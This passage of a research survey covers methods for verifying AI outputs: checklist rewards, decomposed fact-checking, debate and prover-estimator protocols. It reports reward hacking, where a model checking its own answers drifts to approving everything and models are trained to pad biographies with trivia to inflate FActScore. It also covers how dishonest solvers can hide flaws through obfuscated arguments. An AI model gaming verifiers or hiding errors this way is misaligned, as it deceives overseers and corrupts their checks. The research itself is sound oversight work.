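Both verifiers easily satisfy the condition for good responses, but the condition for bad responses is harder to satisfy. With the 20B model's rates and five requirements, it holds only if the response meets at most two of them. A bad response that meets four of the five has an expected score of about 0.755. If a bad response meets more than about half of its requirements, the average won't be the better signal even with unlimited checks, because extra checks reduce the noise but don't lower the response's expected score.

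The all-must-pass rule removes that credit. If a response has five requirements and the 20B model's errors on them are independent, the rule would reject 49% of good responses (1 − 0.873⁵) and catch 84% of bad responses that fail one requirement (1 − 0.283 × 0.873⁴). Both figures are better than those for the whole-response judgment, but with six requirements the rule would reject 56% of good responses. These figures are only illustrative, since errors on the same response are probably correlated.

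The whole-response judgments also look worse than they are. The program that supplied the right answers checks only the formal requirements, while a model judging the whole response may also consider its content. Dash and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a response ending with "Happy Reading!" A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the formal checks, but a judge might reject it because many people class these books as political fiction, and the comparison would count that rejection as a mistake.

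### Training on checklist scores

Dash and colleagues then trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, on each kind of score. They tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check:

| Source of the reward | Checklist average | Whole-response judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

The model scored 73.9% before training. The checklist led by 3.4 points with the weaker verifier and trailed by 0.6 points (about three prompts) with the stronger one. This fits the theory that averaging helps most when whole-response judgments are noisy. It also resembles the finding in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that splitting claims tends to help weaker verifiers more.

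The quality of the checklist mattered more than the size of the verifier. In shorter training runs with the 20B verifier, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it wrote itself, 82.4% with checklists from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the exact requirements from the training data. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, switching to the 120B verifier added only 1.6 points.

The results were much worse when the model learned from its own verdicts. Command R7B answered each request and checked its answer against the list, and training adjusted the same parameters for both jobs. Its reward could rise because its answers got better or because its checks became more lenient, and nothing in the training favoured better answers. The model drifted towards approving everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps.

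Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse with three additions. They trained the model to judge examples with known labels, trained it to judge its own recent answers on which repeated verdicts largely agreed, and penalised it for approving individual items in responses that hadn't passed the whole checklist. With eight verdicts per item, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. This gain was small compared with the gain from an outside verifier, and it still required labelled examples.

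### When every part is true and the whole is false

No rule for combining verdicts can reject a wrong answer if every check correctly passes, which happens when the error lies in how the parts fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike was violent towards Amy, they broke up, and she later went out with John. A summary that puts the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence. Each event did happen, so a verifier that checks them separately will find nothing wrong.

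The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, a language model listed the events, a program shuffled them, and the language model wrote a false summary in which they happened in the shuffled order. The test measures how often a method scores the true summary above the false one, and guessing would get 50%. FActScore, which loses the order of events when it splits the text, got 50.5% using GPT-4o-mini. The same model got 64.2% when it judged whole summaries.

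Zheng and colleagues' remedy, DoveScore, adds a check on the order. It separates events from descriptive facts, checks them all against the source, and then compares the order of the true events in the summary with their order in the source. The score is

a × E × O + (1 − a) × D,

where a is the share of facts that are events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are true, and O is the share of pairs of events in the right order. Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true, and 7 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. Then O is 0.75, and the score is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2, or 80%, where FActScore would give 100%.

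DoveScore got 65.3% on the benchmark, far better than FActScore but only one point better than judging the whole summary. One reason for the small lead may be that DoveScore also uses an average. If two neighbouring events change places, 27 of the 28 pairs are still in order and the score is 97%, even if the swap reverses who is to blame. On the most subtly shuffled stories, DoveScore did slightly worse than whole-summary judgment (57.9% against 58.6%). GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may follow the order of events better.

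An answer can also combine true facts about different people. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked language models for biographies of people whose names have several Wikipedia pages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was an American football figure. FActScore gave the biography 100% because each statement had support on some Wikipedia page. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three people also scored 100%.

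Chiang and Lee's version first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. The Hemming biography's score fell to 71%. Average scores fell by 8% to 16% for the two models that most often mixed people up in the human-checked sample.

A report can also mislead readers by leaving out context. It might say that a company doubled its revenue and gained a million customers, but not that the company had bought a competitor. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) distinguishes whether each fragment is true from how well the fragments together support a conclusion. Checking the fragments establishes only whether each is true, so the verifier also has to ask what a reader would conclude from them and whether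 the sources support that conclusion.

In all these cases, the text makes or implies a claim that the split leaves out: that one event came before another, that two facts concern the same person, or that the company grew without acquisitions. A verifier can catch the error if it adds that claim to its list. But the parts of a long answer can be related in many ways, and when it isn't clear which relations matter, a verifier may do better if it also reads the whole answer once.

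### Padding an answer with trivial facts

Averaging also gives high scores to answers that state the obvious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained a version of Mistral-7B to fill biographies with trivial statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version trained to repeat easy facts scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% with trivial statements.

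CORE selects sub-claims before the verifier checks them. It drops any sub-claim that another selected one already implies, and favours those that would surprise someone who knew only generic facts, such as that the subject is a famous person. With this filter, the score for the trivial biographies fell to 36.2% for Mistral and 0.7% for GPT-2. The score for ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%.

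Padding seems to matter less when nobody is trying to raise the score. *DnDScore* (2024) applied CORE's filter to ordinary model-written text, and FActScore changed by no more than two percent in most settings and by almost four percent in one. The filter matters more when a model trains on the score or someone uses it to choose answers.

### Scores finer than pass or fail

Yes-or-no verdicts discard information that a verifier needs to choose between two good answers. When a language model writes a score of 5, it has assigned a probability to every score on the scale, and 5 was the most likely. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives one answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another answer chances of 60% and 40%, an ordinary judge would score both 5, but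 the weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6.

Kwok and colleagues tested two ways of scoring on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful attempts with failed ones, 26.7% of the comparisons were ties with ordinary scores, and none were ties with averaged probabilities.

Finer scores can break ties in favor of the wrong answer. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query. In the successful attempt, it compared its results with those of the original query on the real database, while in the failed one it tested only on a database it had made itself. In 100 comparisons using ordinary scores on a five-point scale, the successful attempt scored higher 12 times, tied 88 times and never scored lower. With averaged probabilities, it scored higher 69 times and lower 31 times, and a 20-point scale improved this to 77 and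 23. Settling the 88 ties by coin flips would have given about 56 correct choices in total, so the finer scores do carry information. But if ties can be sent to a person, the ordinary scores might be the better choice, since they never favored the failed attempt here.

Fan and colleagues found a similar benefit from graded scores. On one dataset, Mistral-7B ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly with graded scores, but only 31.4% with yes-or-no verdicts. They attribute such losses largely to ties.

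Kwok and colleagues also split the evaluation into three questions: whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Using the scores from any one question identified the better attempt in 75.2% to 76.4% of comparisons, and averaging all three raised this to 78.3%. Some of the gain may come from averaging more scores, because asking the same question 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Further repetitions helped progressively less, since the verifier's biases on hard cases don't average out.

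The full method uses averaged probabilities, eight repetitions and three questions. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, with an average success rate of 83.1%. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, to choose among the attempts raised this to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have given 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, choosing among attempts by three models gave 78.2%, seven tasks more than the 76.8% from always using the best of the three models.

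### Knowing when to doubt the verdict

The results of sub-checks can also show which verdicts should be rechecked. A model's own probabilities are often useless for this. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that when GPT-4.1-mini gave its verdicts in a fixed format, it assigned a probability above 0.999 to at least 99.4% of them, whether they were right or wrong. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities.

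VERDI takes its estimate from the reasoning the judge has already written, so it requires no further calls to the judge. It measures how many of the judge's steps agree with its verdict, how evenly the sub-checks are split, and how many of the judge's quotations appear in the source. A small statistical model combines these with simpler features, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words.

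On three public fact-checking tests, the estimate ranked a correct verdict above an incorrect one 72% to 91% of the time, compared with 37% to 52% for the model's own probabilities. Qi and colleagues also used it at the job site Indeed, in a system that checks model-written text against résumés and job advertisements. For three kinds of check by GPT-5.4-mini, sending the least certain 17% to 23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. In the check on job details, the remaining verdicts were 97.1% accurate, compared with 83.7% for all verdicts. These figures use the best cut-off for each kind of check, so a cut-off chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

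Instructing the judge to work through sub-checks raised its accuracy by 10.0 points on whether the text mentioned relevant skills and by 7.6 on whether claims about the candidate were true. But it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on job details and by 8.6 on logical plausibility. Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed 67 such labels. With about 476 examples for each criterion, the two drops amount to roughly 105 verdicts, so outdated labels can't be the whole explanation. The sub-checks were probably also too strict.

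The estimate depends less on sub-checks than its design suggests, since it worked about as well when the judge simply explained its reasoning step by step. The all-must-pass rule can also make the estimate misleading. When a verifier correctly rejects an answer because one of its ten claims is false, the other nine steps support accepting it. And when the judge is consistently wrong, its steps give little sign of the mistake. In 59% of the errors on one public test, at least four-fifths of the judge's steps agreed with its mistaken verdict.

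## Checking an argument whose author may be dishonest

Honest mistakes can fall anywhere in an argument, but a dishonest solver can choose an argument whose mistake is hard for the verifier to find. Training can have the same effect without any intention to deceive, because rewarding a model whenever its answers pass also rewards flaws that the verifier misses.

One defence is to bring in a second party that gains from exposing any flaw in the argument. If that party finds one, the verifier has very little left to check.

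### Settling a dispute by halving

Suppose two parties run the same 1,024-step computation and report different results. The judge can't run the whole computation, so it asks both for the state of the computation (everything in its memory) after step 512. If the two states match, the parties diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Each further question halves the remaining steps, so after ten questions in all, only one is left. The parties agree on the state before that step but not on the state after it. The judge runs the step and rejects any party whose claim doesn't match the result. A million-step computation would take 20 questions.

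Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, turned this idea into a protocol for a client with a weak computer who pays several untrusted servers to do a computation. They proved that the client gets the right result if at least one server is honest, and they tested a prototype on real cloud servers. The servers identify each state by its hash, a short fingerprint, so the proof assumes that nobody can find two states with the same hash. Honest servers must also get identical results from identical steps. If every server is dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result, for example when they all report the same one and there is no dispute to settle.

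*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Identical results are hard to get because different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). Fixing the order added about 60% to the resources needed to train or run a small Llama model. The judge repeats only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes less than ten times the resources of the original computation. A cryptographic proof needs no second party but takes at least 10,000 times the resources of the original computation.

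Halving works only if the task breaks into steps that both parties can reproduce. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that the known protocols don't seem to apply directly to questions about a model that the parties can use but not look inside.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar contest for questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

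One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also give a count for each half, and says 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. Bob knows the second count should be 75 and disputes it. Alice must then split the 76 between the two halves of that range, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number. If that number is 1,023, which Alice counts as prime, the judge only has to confirm that it equals 3 × 341.

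Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. With a solver but no opponent, the same judge could decide only problems in NP.

The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. They prove that for s operations the judge needs to read only about log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations. Twenty of those bits give the location Bob chose, and the other three are the values to check there.

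Both theorems assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in a real debate. They also warn that the debaters must be about equally strong, and that halving fails for processes that involve chance. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that a thousand coin flips all came up heads, and no single flip would look wrong.

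The only measurement in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. One program argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, although a win required beating all nine possible lies. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The test favoured the honest debater, because neither debater could lie about a pixel.

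### Judges who each see one step

The research organisation Ought tested a related method with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the full review, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and one failed step was enough to reject the whole argument.

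Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, and guessed right on 20 of 51 claims. Ought then compared three versions, choosing cut-offs for each that kept nearly all the accepted claims true:

| What the argument contained | False claims caught | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| The claim and quotations | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

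The arguments helped, but the method still rejected more than half of the true claims. The figures also overstate its accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. In the last row, one sceptical judge was enough to reject an argument. With the same arguments and a less extreme setting, the method caught 16 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones, which isn't much better than chance.

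Ought concluded that judging steps separately can expose some bad arguments, but that the method was brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step. The results didn't show that adding sub-claims helped. The claims were also unusually well suited to the method, since Ought's staff had written them to fit short arguments.

The errors show how an author can mislead a judge with genuine evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", and a judge who saw only those words could easily believe the claim. The review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was spread over several passages and wouldn't fit into a short rebuttal. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the less extreme setting, judges had not noticed that evidence was missing.

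### Flaws that nobody can find

Ought's arguments had only about four steps on average, so people could check every step. A flaw is easier to hide in a longer argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, studied debates between people about physics problems and found ways to stop several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which reach a false conclusion through many plausible steps. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which, even if both know that the conclusion is false.

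Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to describe how a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, because if A is true, "if A, then F" leads from a truth to a falsehood. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way with new statements, which gives four assertions, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

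This defeats the halving method. In the disputed computation, the honest party knows the correct state at every point, so it always knows which half contains the error. Here the honest debater has to guess, and will guess right ten times in a row in only one debate out of 1,024. The replies to Wentworth noted that a flaw may be easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but nobody can point out this one.

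Factoring very large numbers provides a more concrete example. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual factor. An opponent who could always pick out the false claim could also factor the number, which no one is known to be able to do if the number is large enough.

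Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they found no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim an honest argument has an error somewhere.

### Why checking steps at random fails

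As with factual statements, a few random checks rarely find a rare error. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 100 random steps finds it 10% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability takes 950 checks. In a million-step argument, the same probability of finding an error takes about 3,000 checks if 1,000 steps are wrong, but 950,000 if only one is.

False rejections also add up over so many checks. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps will reject 63% of sound arguments after 100 checks. If an argument has one flaw per 1,000 steps and the same judge catches 99% of wrong steps, only about one in eleven of the steps the judge rejects will be wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics arguments, where judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

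They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to overturn the conclusion. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of this kind.

The logical recipe is a proof, but the claim about physics rests on examples that the researchers constructed. A commenter asked whether other experts could find the flaws in those examples, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The commenter also suggested debating whether an argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that such intuition can be hard to justify to a lay judge.

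### Making the author locate the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches a question that the human judge can settle. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about the direction, and loses points if she was wrong.

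Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and the judge immediately decides whether the sub-claim is true. Alice gains 0.1 points if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. If Bob had to name the false sub-claim, as in the older form of debate, Alice would win nine times out of ten.

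The new rules can also hurt an honest Alice. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps, all of them essential, and Bob gives each a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If no two errors occur together, these chances add up to 100%, so Bob's estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false. But each estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting one.

To rule this out, the theorem requires the honest argument to be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. For the argument with 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 1,000. A claim supported by many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug fails only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong,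 so ρ is 40/10, or 4.

The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice who gives a stable argument, and knows the answer to every sub-claim in it, can expect to gain points whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average gain low, even if the argument is unstable. Instability therefore leads to false rejections but doesn't help false arguments pass. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts of an argument with a program such as Lean and the rest by debate.

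Even with these guarantees, the method could require a lot of computation. Training needs about ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels of splitting. An argument with 1,024 essential steps, split in half ten times, would need about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 debates, which is no better than picking steps at random. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

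The proof constructs Bob's strategy from the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it. The way the original version defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Tests with language models

Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, ran the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models, using reasoning tasks on long texts. They report that the incentives did not work as intended, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

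Ordinary debate has had more encouraging results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes training models on mathematics problems with another model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's scores, the scores kept rising, but the model's real accuracy soon peaked and fell. When two models debated, both the judge's scores and real accuracy rose.

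*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. On code, logic and mathematics tasks, debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The successful pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash. These judges aren't far behind the debaters in ability, so the results are weak evidence about whether debate would help people judge systems much more capable than themselves.

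### Limiting the risk for every false claim

All these experiments measure average performance, which can hide a weakness that a dishonest solver could exploit. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of false answers because 5% of them contain a kind of error that it never notices. A solver that learns to make only that kind of error will get every false answer accepted. The theorem about prover-estimator debate holds whatever strategy Alice uses, but it also averages over questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on each one.

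In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person questions a language model about a claim and checks its replies. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. The paper proves that the probability of accepting any given false claim stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, whatever the model says. The theorem doesn't require the checks to be independent, but it does require a known limit on how often each check can pass a false claim, including through the person's own mistakes.

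Freivalds' test for matrix products limits the chance that a wrong product passes, and five successful trials reduce that risk to about 3% if the person carries them out correctly. Another example is a conference schedule that has to meet 20 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at once. If the schedule violates one of them, a check of one requirement chosen at random passes 95% of the time. Bringing the risk below 5% takes 59 such checks, so checking all 20 requirements once is easier. For an argument with one flawed step in 1,000, reaching the same risk takes about 3,000 random checks, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

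Here too, the chance of rejecting a true claim grows with the number of rounds. If each round has a 2% chance of an inadequate reply from the model or a mistake by the person, a true claim has about a 90% chance of passing five rounds, but only about a 30% chance of passing 59.

Anyone who uses the theorem must also justify the limit for each kind of check, which is the hardest part. This is possible for a random test with known odds, but a language model that judges whether a source supports a claim has no such limit, and a dishonest solver could exploit its biases. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that the second model never had to revise were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the arguments for deliberately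 wrong answers. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how often a human verifier would make mistakes.
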